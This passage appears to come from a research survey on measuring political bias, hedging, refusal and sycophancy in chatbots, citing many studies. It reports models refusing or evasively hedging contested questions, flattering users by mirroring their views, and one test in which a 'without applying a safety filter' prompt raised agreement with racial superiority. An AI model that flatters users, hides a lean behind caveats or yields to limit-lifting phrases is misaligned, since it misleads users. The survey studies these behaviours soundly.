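Parties usually publish their positions, so researchers can compare a chatbot's answers with them without running a survey. But the midpoint between parties can move when a party changes its position.

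Suppose one party wants to admit 600,000 immigrants a year and the other wants 1.4 million. A chatbot that recommends a million is at the midpoint. If the first party then cuts its figure to 200,000, the midpoint falls to 800,000, and the chatbot's unchanged answer is now 200,000 on the pro-immigration side. A score based on public opinion won't change if voters haven't changed their minds. A party can therefore make chatbots look biased against it by becoming more extreme, and a company that keeps its chatbot at the midpoint will reward the party for doing so.

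With more than two parties, researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each one. If they weight parties equally, a party with 5% of the vote shifts the midpoint as much as one with 30%. The Chalmers comparison avoided this by measuring the distance to each Swedish party separately, but this left it without a zero point. Parties can also agree on an issue that divides voters. If both main parties support a trade agreement that 40% of voters oppose, a chatbot that presents the opponents' case fairly will look biased against both parties.

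### What the evidence supports

Another candidate for the zero point is whatever the evidence supports, or whatever most experts conclude from it. This is the right standard for factual questions, but evidence can't settle the part of a dispute that is about values. Experts' opinions on that part will reflect their own values as well as their knowledge.

Accuracy may also conflict with a centrist score. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to prefer true statements also makes it prefer left-wing ones. They used reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training so that it learns to write replies that score well. They took small raw models in three sizes and trained each on four collections of true and false statements, including science questions and facts from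 Wikipedia. Little of this material was about politics, and they removed what they found. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics.

The left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training data. Larger models usually leaned further left. There are several possible explanations:

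- Left-wing statements are more often true. In that case the lean should be strongest where the evidence is clearest, but the topics don't fit this well. Combining the overall and topic effects in the study's regression gives a left-wing lean of 0.23 on labour unions and only 0.07 on climate change. On the death penalty, the models preferred right-wing statements by 0.15, and on taxes by 0.03.
- True statements and left-wing statements share a style. Fulay and colleagues checked this with a simple model that learns only from short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on facts that other language models had written, but not on the other three collections.
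- The raw models had already absorbed associations between factual writing and left-wing positions, for example from the kinds of websites where both appear. The researchers suggest that earlier training may explain some of the differences between topics, but they didn't test it.
- The test itself leans. GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs of political statements, and it may have made the left-wing ones sound more factual. The researchers acknowledge that generated statements can carry the biases of the model that wrote them.

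Fulay and colleagues show that a developer can remove political content from training data and still get a model with a political lean. They do not establish what causes the lean. Their result doesn't show that the truth is left-wing, and because they tested small reward models, it doesn't show how much of a modern chatbot's lean comes from training for accuracy.

### Refusing to take sides

Santurkar and colleagues count a refusal as a response that conveys an opinion, even though refusing every political question can look like the safest form of neutrality because it leaves a chatbot with no measurable direction. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) notes that refusal frustrates users and can keep people from learning about their own rights. Refusal is also biased if the chatbot refuses one side more often, as happened with voting advice in Hungary.

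Refusing also requires deciding which questions are political. Fisher and colleagues asked several models from 2024 and early 2025 about 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought a model should simply answer. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. The declaration bans slavery and torture, so treating its contents as open to debate is hardly neutral. But it was the researchers who judged these questions closed. The answers were also labeled automatically, and two people who checked a small sample agreed with the labels only 75% of the time.

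### Whether full neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no standard of neutrality can fully succeed. They use "neutrality" to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. All five main premises of their argument face objections.

Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality itself rests on values. A chatbot that presents both sides is already committed to tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. This is true, but a football referee also enforces rules that somebody chose and can still be neutral between the teams. Fisher and colleagues partly concede this objection, accepting that neutrality in how people justify political principles may be possible for anyone who accepts the values behind it.

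They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. This is a strong argument against calling a chatbot neutral because it always recommends a compromise. A 15-week limit on abortion, for example, is a compromise that many people on both sides oppose. The argument is weaker against a reply that sets out both cases and recommends nothing, since that reply doesn't take a moderate position. The chatbot still has to choose which arguments to include, but some choices are clearly fairer than others.

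Another premise is that silence helps the stronger side. This is often true in a war between a large country and a small one. In the American abortion dispute, both sides are large and well organised, so it is hard to tell which one a chatbot's silence would help.

Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can verify neutrality, because the effects of a reply are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. But a reply could be neutral even if nobody can verify it. This premise is also in tension with the one about silence, which assumes that we do know something about effects. Researchers can instead study a chatbot's conduct by comparing how it treats matching requests from opposing sides, which doesn't require them to know the effects of its replies or anyone's intentions.

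The last premise is technical. Models learn from biased human writing and ratings, and because their replies vary by chance, even a model neutral on average would sometimes favour a side. The bias in the data shows that neutrality is hard to achieve with current methods, not that it is impossible. The random variation is a problem for users, who see their own reply and not the average, but it matters less for deciding whether a chatbot favours one party across millions of conversations.

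Together, these premises make a good case that no single zero point is neutral for every dispute and every population. They don't rule out a chatbot being neutral between two named sides on a particular question, which is what most people want from it.

Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it comes in degrees. They propose eight ways to do this. In a single reply, a chatbot can refuse, offer related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. Across all its replies, it can treat every user alike or mirror each user's views, and its developer can publish the chatbot's leanings. The eighth is to have many chatbots with different leanings, as with newspapers.

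Some of these definitions conflict. Ministral, which mostly told users they were right whichever way they leaned, would do well at mirroring users and badly at treating them alike. Calling such a model "80% neutral" makes little sense without specifying the kind of neutrality. Stray and colleagues define neutrality by equal approval from both sides, and reject both the zero of a political test and the distribution of public opinion as standards. Companies have their own definitions of bias, which mostly concern equal treatment.

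### What the US government requires

The US government has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

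The order sets no zero point and no maximum score. Its rule for developers concerns intention and disclosure, so an accidental left-wing lean would arguably not break it. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or test results, which is close to one of the approximations Fisher and colleagues suggest.

The definition isn't even-handed, because the only dogma it names is one that the right opposes. Under the order, DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as systemic racism. But a chatbot can hardly explain the case for affirmative action without mentioning systemic racism, and the order doesn't specify whether explaining a concept counts as incorporating it.

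The White House budget office issued its guidance that December in Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which repeats the definition of neutrality without the words "such as DEI". The memo required agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, and to give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of political prompts, but the memo doesn't define a passing result. National security systems are exempt, although the budget office encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

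Vendors objected when the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a contract clause based on the principles. One industry coalition said that contractors who don't control a model cannot guarantee its neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version dropped the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of the principles. It asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

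The GSA's AI acquisitions clause doesn't define "ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She fears that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they dislike.

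The GSA clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a policy that the agency can use before it completes formal rulemaking. The agency plans to add it to its standing contracts with suppliers on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The order still binds agencies despite the clause's softer wording. On October 20, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that compliance with the order and the budget office's memo is mandatory, and gave them template contract language to adapt to each purchase (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

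## Measuring hedging

Because a direction score can't tell a refusal from a balanced answer, researchers have to measure hedging separately.

### Five forms and how to score them

Hedging takes five main forms, and one reply can combine several of them, as Röttger and colleagues found in many of the invalid quiz answers they read. A rater who can tick only one box per reply loses information, so it is better to record each form separately. Two careful raters could still disagree about the borderline cases below.

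- Refusal: the reply contains nothing about the substance of the question. Suppose a chatbot declines to discuss whether abortion should be legal but lists the current law in three countries. One rater calls this a refusal because the reply avoids the dispute, and another doesn't because the user learned something about the subject.
- Disclaimer: the chatbot states that it has no opinions or shouldn't share them, as in "as an AI, I have no opinions". A borderline case is "People weigh this differently, and it isn't for me to settle." It could be a disclaimer or an ordinary remark about a dispute over values.
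- Neutral option: the chatbot picks the middle of the scale. If the options are that taxes on the rich should rise, fall or stay about the same, "stay about the same" could be a way of avoiding the question or a vote for the present tax rates.
- Two-sided presentation without a verdict: the reply gives at least one real argument for each side and states no preference. Suppose an even summary of the carbon tax debate ends with "Most economists favour the tax." One rater reads the last sentence as a fact and another as a verdict.
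- Qualified verdict: the reply states a preference and limits it with a caveat, a counterargument or an expression of doubt. "The tax is worth having if households get the money back" could be a hedge, or simply a precise position.

Published scoring rules differ on what counts as a refusal. The grading instructions in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reserve "refusal" for replies that don't engage with the topic, and give a roughly balanced reply the middle score of 3. Bruinsma and colleagues also count a reply as a refusal if it avoids doing what the user asked. If a user asks for a speech against the carbon tax and gets an even summary of both sides, the reply scores 3 under the first rule and could be a refusal under the second. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) counts every answer that takes no position as a refusal. A refusal rate is therefore hard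 to interpret without the scoring rule behind it.

Some researchers score how heavily a reply hedges, as well as whether it does. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 (a confident argument with no caveats) to 5 (so many caveats that the position is hard to find). A separate refusal scale runs from 1 (the chatbot did exactly what the user asked) to 5 (it declined and offered nothing else). Graders must ignore caveats when scoring refusal, which makes sense because a chatbot can write the speech a user asked for and still fill it with caveats. Anthropic's tests also score refusals and opposing perspectives separately.

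Amayuelas and colleagues compared three LLM graders on hedging and refusal. The graders' hedging scores agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.73. On refusal, two graders agreed (0.73), but the third's scores ran in the opposite direction, apparently because it reversed the scale. Scoring a few obvious refusals by hand before the study starts, and comparing those scores with the graders', would catch this mistake.

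### Three chatbots and two ways to count

Chatbots A and B, from the earlier ten-question example, both had a direction score of 0. Suppose A chose the neutral option every time. A third chatbot, C, declines five of the questions and gives a mildly left-wing answer (−1) to the other five.

| | Direction, refusals dropped | Direction, refusals count as 0 | Hedging rate, neutral option counts as hedging | Hedging rate, neutral option counts as a position |
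|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A: neutral on all ten | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Chatbot B: −2 on five, +2 on five | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Chatbot C: −1 on five, declines five | −1 | −0.5 | 50% | 50% |

C leans twice as far left when the researcher drops its refusals as when the researcher scores them as 0. Both figures are defensible. The first measures C's lean when it takes a side, and the second measures the average lean a user meets over all ten questions. Neither shows where C would have stood on the questions it declined. If those five answers could have been anything from −2 to +2, C's average over all ten could be anywhere from −1.5 to +0.5, so we couldn't tell which side it favours. Timoneda calculates bounds because the answers a system gives may not be typical of the ones it withholds.

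The coding of the neutral option matters even more for A, which is the most evasive of the three under one coding and as forthright as B under the other. No general rule can settle how to code neutral answers, because "about the same" is a real answer to a question about tax rates, while "neither agree nor disagree" on abortion could mean many things. It is safest to report the share of refusals, the share of neutral answers and the direction of the rest separately. For C, these would be 50%, 0% and −1.

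A test of whether a chatbot helps both sides can also miss hedging. Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models argue for and against positions on 14 topics. Their grader judged Mistral Large equally willing to help both sides in 98.8% of pairs, yet the model hedged its arguments against a position slightly more than those in favour.

### A two-stage statistical model

In a pilot study presented at the GEM workshop in 2025, Wachter and colleagues used a statistical model to separate avoidance from ideological position. The model first estimates how likely a chatbot is to avoid a question, then estimates the chatbot's position using only the questions it answered.

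The first stage applies item response theory to avoidance. In its standard form, the model is:

probability of avoiding item i = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)))

Here θ is the chatbot's general tendency to avoid questions. The item's threshold, βᵢ, is the tendency at which a chatbot avoids it half the time, and αᵢ measures how sharply the item separates evasive chatbots from forthright ones. If two items both have α = 2, a chatbot with θ = 1 would avoid the one with a threshold of 0 about 88% of the time and the one with a threshold of 2 about 12% of the time. A plain refusal rate counts both items equally, so a chatbot could look evasive just because the quiz contained many items with low thresholds.

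The second stage estimates a separate θ for left–right position. It doesn't assume that the options are evenly spaced, so "strongly agree" may be a small step beyond "agree" on one statement and a big step on another.

Wachter and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model, each in three versions: the original, one trained to lean left and one trained to lean right. They gave each version 105 statements, asked it 105 times how far it agreed with each one, and let it answer in its own words. Another language model sorted the answers into four levels of agreement, plus "prefer not to answer". The table shows how often each version avoided answering.

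| | Original | Trained left | Trained right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

GPT-3.5 seldom took a clear position when it could answer freely, which fits the results of other tests that didn't force a choice. But hedged answers can still favor one side, and this method discards them before measuring ideological direction. The figures therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that ordinary chatbots, and ChatGPT in particular, are far less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed.

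The four levels of agreement also had no middle category, so a thoughtful two-sided answer had to count as "prefer not to answer". Wachter and colleagues left out the middle category because studies of human surveys show that people pick it when they mildly agree, when they are undecided, and when they would rather not reveal their view. This avoids that ambiguity in the position scores but moves it into the avoidance rate. The study also calibrates its items on six versions of two old models, and thousands of repeated answers can't make up for so few respondents.

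The table does show how easily hedging can disappear. GPT-3.5's avoidance fell from over 90% to under 2% in the left-wing and right-wing versions, which had a system prompt telling them which values to reflect and extra training on at most a few dozen short examples.

### The Political Overton Window

The Overton window is the range of political views that people consider acceptable to express at a given time. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, borrow the idea to describe which political views a model will and won't voice. They had each model write an essay on every proposition of the Political Compass Test, first as itself and then in eight extreme roles, such as an authoritarian on the economic left. GPT-3.5 sorted the essays into five levels of agreement, with refusals handled separately. On 248 essays that both researchers also judged, GPT-3.5 matched their judgments of whether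 the essay agreed or disagreed with the proposition 90.3% of the time.

The eight roles give eight positions on the test's chart, and the window is the percentage of the chart's area that they cover. The window is large if a model plays every role faithfully, and tiny if it stays neutral or refuses regardless of the role. Among the 27 models in the results, windows ranged from 0.3% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and eight models covered more than half the chart. Most models were unable or unwilling to voice authoritarian views of either the left or the right, or views that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal. They had much less trouble voicing extreme left-liberal views.

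The window can show differences between models that a single position can't. Without a role, GPT-4 scored (−0.6, −0.5) and DeepSeek-V2 scored (−0.7, 0.1), so a standard quiz would place them close together near the centre. But GPT-4's window covered 45.1% of the chart, while DeepSeek-V2's covered only 5.6%. A user asking for a speech from an unfamiliar point of view would probably notice the difference quickly.

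Placing hedged answers on a chart can be misleading. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have exactly the same default position, (0.4, 2.4), which the study labels as centrist on economics and authoritarian on social questions. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely because they hold the same views. Perhaps nearly all their default essays were neutral or refusals, in which case the scoring formula would have produced the shared position, and it would not measure either model's politics.

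A small window doesn't prove unwillingness either, because some of the models were small and may have been bad at playing a role. The area also doesn't measure how good the essays were or identify which propositions the models had trouble with. A model can have a wide window without being neutral. GPT-5-mini had one of the widest, at 62.5%, and one of the most left-liberal defaults, at (−6.2, −6.3). *Coordinates of Capability*, a survey of evaluation methods by Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), also treats range and average position as separate properties. It cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which covering more viewpoints was associated with somewhat lower scores for political neutrality.

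### The No-Consensus Benchmark

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that hedges when answering a question also stays neutral in other tasks. Its No-Consensus Benchmark takes questions from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, social norms, personal tastes, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. Each question has two defensible answers.

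The models performed four tasks. In the first, they answered a question and could agree, disagree or call it debatable. In the second, they judged an argument for each side separately, scoring it from 0 to 10. In the third, they judged the two arguments against each other and could declare a tie. In the fourth, two copies of a model debated for three rounds, and a third copy picked the winner or called a draw. The table shows how often each model was neutral on 100 controversial questions from the website ProCon. In the judging tasks, neutral means a tie.

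| Model | Answering | Scoring separately | Comparing | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 23% | 18% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 32% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 26% | 0.3% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 30% | 13% | 38% |

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training models to give nuanced answers may create only a "facade of neutrality". But the sharp drop in neutrality when models judge arguments has a more innocent explanation. The instructions asked which answer was more helpful, accurate and detailed, so a judge could prefer one side's argument without agreeing with that side. When the researchers replaced the arguments with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o declared a tie on 98% of the ProCon questions. They attribute this to the answers being too short to judge. That may be right, but it is also what one would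 expect if the judge had been comparing the writing. A better test would switch which side has the stronger argument and check whether the judge still favours the same side.

Offering a neutral option can greatly increase measured hedging. The benchmark includes questions on which websites give conflicting evidence, such as whether Adam and Eve were real people. GPT-4o was neutral on 85% of these when the prompt offered a neutral verdict, but on 31% when it answered freely. The effect was smaller on the ProCon questions, where the figures were 94% and 78%. GPT-4o also graded its own free answers, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

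### Hedging one side more than the other

A chatbot can state no preference and still favour a side by qualifying the other side's claims. For example, it might say, "Supporters point out that a carbon tax cuts emissions. Opponents claim, though this is disputed, that it may hurt poorer families." Both sides get about the same number of words, but "point out" presents the supporters' claim as fact, while "claim", "though this is disputed" and "may" cast doubt on the opponents' claim.

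*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* has its LLM graders mark a reply for framing bias if it contains "asymmetric hedging that favors one side". That gives only a yes or no. For a number, a rater could list every claim made on behalf of each side, note which ones carry a qualification, and calculate:

one-sided hedging = share of opponents' claims qualified − share of supporters' claims qualified

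If a reply qualifies three of the opponents' four claims and one of the supporters' four, it scores 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, in the supporters' favour. A score of 0 means the reply qualifies both sides' claims at the same rate, whether it has many caveats or none. The method can mistake accuracy for bias, because some claims deserve more caveats than others. If the evidence for one side's forecast is thin, an accurate reply will say so, and its score will look like bias. Raters should therefore check factual claims against the evidence first, and be most suspicious of extra caveats on statements of value.

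Another approach is to compare replies to matched requests, since each reply might seem reasonable on its own. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam and then Christianity. It declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead, and stressed how varied Muslims are. For Christianity, it gave criticisms under ten headings, from abuse by clergy to authoritarian politics, and kept most of its caveats for the end.

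A single pair of replies proves little, because replies vary by chance and matched subjects are never exactly alike. For example, Christians are a majority in the United States and Muslims a small minority, which some people would consider a good reason to take extra care when writing about Muslims. Phan and colleagues therefore average over many pairs, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan.

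Amayuelas and colleagues made the largest measurement of one-sided hedging, using about 74,000 texts they collected in 16 languages. On their five-point scale, arguments against a position contained more hedging than arguments for it, by 0.43 points on average. The gap was in the same direction in every language and in all 11 models, ranging from 0.11 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Aya Expanse. The models gave only 790 outright refusals, but they refused 2.86 times as many requests to argue against a position as requests to argue for one. Three models accounted for most of that difference.

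This is good evidence of lopsided hedging, but not of a left-wing lean. The positions include "environmental policies" and "gender policies", but also "national identity", "defense operations" and "security measures". Few people on either side of politics would want some of the opposing editorials, such as those against democratic governance or medical services, so a model may add caveats because the request is hard to defend. To show a political lean, researchers would need to choose positions that people in each camp hold and ask for the case for and against each one.

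Hedging can also depend on who is asking. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, in which the user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT took whichever side the user was on, and Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users, though it didn't adopt their view, and with almost nobody else. As with voting advice in Hungary, an average over all users would hide these differences, so researchers have to compare hedging rates between groups of users as well as between sides of the argument.

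### Identity questions and economic questions

The evidence that chatbots hedge more on identity questions than on economic ones is suggestive at best. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, models helped the two sides least evenly on gender, immigration and climate change. The grader judged 60 to 75% of the pairs on those topics even-handed, against more than 82% on each of the other 11. Gender and immigration fit the pattern, but climate change isn't an identity question, and models were more even-handed on religion and national identity. None of the 14 topics was about taxes or wages. The grades also measure willingness to help, which is related to hedging but not the same.

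Wachter and colleagues included both identity and economic statements in their test but put them on a single scale. The statement that best separated evasive models from forthright ones was an economic one, about whether government should put opportunities for growth ahead of economic equality. So models don't evade only identity questions, but neither study shows which kind they evade more. A fair comparison would need identity and economic questions that share a format and divide the public about equally. Otherwise, a difference in hedging could just reflect how controversial the chosen questions were.

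### Respect for the user, or evasion

The best argument for hedging is that users should decide contested value questions for themselves. A chatbot has no special authority on how to weigh a fetus's life against a woman's freedom, and it talks to far more people than any columnist does. If it gives only the strongest considerations on each side, it helps users think without nudging millions of them in the same direction. Wachter and colleagues take a similar view and treat a one-sided answer to an ideologically sensitive question as a failure of alignment.

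Critics call chatbots' refusal to take sides on political questions evasive, and some evidence supports them. All six systems Timoneda tested took the user's side on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. He concludes that the systems are able to take political sides but hold back as a matter of policy. Their answers about pizza may only show a tendency to agree with users, but they still make "as an AI, I have no opinions" a poor explanation for not taking a side on abortion. A more honest explanation would be "I've been designed not to take sides on this."

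The more serious criticism is that hedging conceals a lean. Users can discount an opinion that a chatbot states openly, but not one hidden in its choice of caveats. Pradhan and colleagues measured this kind of covert steering, but hedging doesn't always involve it. Muse rarely reached a verdict and barely leaned towards its own side.

The form of hedging therefore matters. A refusal shows little respect for the user's judgment because it gives them no arguments or information to weigh. A fair two-sided answer is the most defensible form when a question really is contested, though it may frustrate a user who asks for a verdict. A disclaimer followed by a one-sided argument is the worst combination, because the disclaimer encourages the reader to trust the argument.

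Making a model more balanced doesn't necessarily require more hedging. Phan and colleagues explain that rewarding a model only for balance pushes it towards caution and refusal, since an empty answer is easy to balance. They trained a small model with a reward that combined balance and helpfulness, so an unhelpful reply earned nothing however balanced it was. Its score for treating matched topics alike rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Training and testing used the same list of biased techniques, which probably inflates the final scores, but a different language model did the final grading.

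## Asking the same question in another way

A score for direction or hedging describes answers to one version of a question. A chatbot is robust on an issue if it takes the same position when the question's wording, order, format or language changes. Coherence is a separate property, which describes whether its positions on different questions are consistent with each other. To test robustness, researchers swap the order of the options, replace one term with another, translate the question, change the instructions around it, or add a line about the person asking.

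Studies that reword questions usually report either the average shift in answers between versions or the share of answers that change sides. One measure can be large when the other is small. On a scale from −2 to +2, a chatbot that moves from +1.8 to +0.6 shifts by 1.2 points but stays on the same side, while a move from +0.1 to −0.1 counts as a change of sides even though the shift is only 0.2 points.

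### Which position comes first

Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, tested the effect of order on answers about 19 disputes that often divide people within the same political camp. One is sex work, which Germany and New Zealand regulate as a legal trade, while Sweden punishes the buyers. Another is nuclear power, which France still uses and Germany has abandoned. Each question sets out two positions, and the model places its answer between them on a five-point scale. This keeps it from agreeing with both, as GPT-3.5 did with two opposing statements about welfare.

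Nikolaev asked each question with its two positions in both orders and sorted the results into stances, indifference and inconsistency. If 1 means strong support for the position listed first and 5 means strong support for the one listed second, a model with a real preference should give opposite scores in the two orders, as in these invented examples.

| Original order | Positions swapped | Result |
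|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Stance: strong support for the same position both times |
| 4 | 2 | Stance: mild support for the same position both times |
| 3 | 3 | Indifference |
| 4 | 4 | Inconsistency: mild support for whichever position came second |

Averaging the scores from the two orders would hide the difference between the last two rows. The scores in the last row become 4 and 2 when converted back to the original order, and they average to 3, the same as the indifferent model's.

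The models rarely gave neutral answers and were often inconsistent, tending to lean weakly towards whichever position came second. A quiz that presented the positions in only one order would have recorded many of these weak leans as opinions. Larger models were neither more consistent nor more neutral than smaller ones. But where the models did take a stance, their stances were remarkably similar. Favouring the second position can't explain this similarity, because it would have shown up as inconsistency.

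Yes-or-no questions are harder to check. A model that approves of a carbon tax should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?" If it answers "yes" to both, it might be biased toward the word "yes", toward the option printed first, or toward endorsing whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that flipping the question once can't separate these explanations. Researchers would also need to print "no" first in half the prompts and replace the two words with arbitrary labels in some of them. Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the way earlier studies presented the options had distorted their conclusions about models' moral preferences.

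### Fourteen languages and three ways of answering

Debevc and colleagues tried to measure how much each feature of a prompt matters. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3, in 14 languages. They also varied the instructions, the answer labels, the order of the options and several other features. With a political role included, there were 134,400 possible combinations, so they sampled 300 for each condition, using every setting about equally often.

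A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score (0, +4.36), which looks strongly authoritarian even though it reflects only the order of the options. The researchers therefore used four arrangements of options and labels so that this kind of bias would average out to zero.

They also compared three protocols. In the first, they read the model's choice directly from its probabilities. In the second, the model wrote an answer and then chose the option that matched it. The third was the same as the second, except that the Qwen models used their reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before replying. The table gives the effects on a scale from −10 to +10, where negative numbers are economically left or socially libertarian.

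| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Language | Often about 0.5 to 0.8 points |
| Writing an answer before choosing | −0.65 economic, −0.72 social, but both could be zero |
| Writing with reasoning before choosing | −1.91 economic, −1.54 social |
| Reasoning on instead of off | −0.33 economic; −0.20 social, which could be zero |
| Telling the model to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter" (written answers) | +0.59 to +3.12 social, depending on the model |
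| A reminder that this is a political test | Usually slightly closer to the centre |
| Options before the question | Smaller than the effect of language |
| Storing the model's numbers less precisely | The smallest effect in the larger models |

The comparisons between direct and written choices rest on only 12 matching prompts per model, so the estimated differences are rough. The comparison of reasoning on and off has many more matches, but the two modes also used different sampling settings. Reasoning shifted the scores and made them less scattered. The typical spread on the social axis fell by almost half, and someone could easily mistake that smaller spread for a more accurate measurement of the same position.

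Changing the language shifted the scores but kept their relative positions. Models told to play a left-libertarian scored closer to that corner than to the opposite one in every language. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian shifted the scores about as much as French or German did. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models apply much the same political framework in every language, with some variation from translation. They varied the language but not the user's country, so the study can't show how a chatbot would treat a Slovenian who writes in English.

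When the prompt included the phrase "safety filter", agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on a four-option scale. The models were most likely following the prompt when they agreed, so trying to remove a model's caution in this way may not reveal its real opinions.

### Loaded terms and built-in assumptions

Political opponents often use different words for the same thing. *Framing the Narrative* tests whether models move towards the side whose words the user has chosen, a behaviour it calls ideological mimicry. It covers ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and tests seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) and three closed ones. For example, one statement is that Britain should give military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and its counterpart is that Britain should give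 it "to the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation".

Switching to one side's terms moved the answers towards that side by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The next table shows how often the switch changed which side a model supported.

| | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Nearly all the multiple-choice reversals among the closed models came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9% of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. The 9.8% figure is uncertain, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which LLM graded the answers. Loaded terms moved answers most on Gaza and gun control, by about a point, and least on immigration, by 0.28 points, even though "illegal immigrant" is one of the best-known loaded terms in politics.

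The study also tested questions with a built-in assumption, such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" The opposing version asks how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits. Assumptions like these moved answers by 1.14 points on average. But the two questions are about different things, and a careful economist could accept parts of both premises. In the multiple-choice version, the models rated two separate claims about immigration. I therefore put much more weight on the 0.74 than on the 1.14. The paper also warns that the premise results may partly reflect agreement with the claims.

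Even the switched terms aren't perfect synonyms. "Unprovoked invasion" contains a factual claim that "special military operation" leaves out, and a well-informed model has reason to respond to that claim. The reversals are harder to justify, since the policy was the same each time.

Terms and premises from the side that liberals tended to favour moved answers by 0.74 points compared with neutrally worded survey questions (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), while those from the other side moved them by only 0.23. A single score for how easily a model's answers move would hide this difference.

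### Who is asking and what they think

A model is sycophantic if it adjusts its answer to please the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* separately measures how models respond to a user's political identity and to a user's stated opinion. Thirteen models commented on 450 invented news events, each with evidence for the left and the right. Some prompts described the user as one of nine political types from a Pew classification, some included a first-person opinion with no hint of identity, and some gave both an identity and an opinion. LLM graders scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

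The table shows the difference between a model's responses to right-wing and left-wing cues. A positive number means the model moved towards the user.

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi followed the label closely but moved away from stated opinions, while Llama and Mistral responded more to opinions. Across all 13 models, those that ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other (correlation −0.76). A test that used only opinions would have rated Kimi as one of the least sycophantic models.

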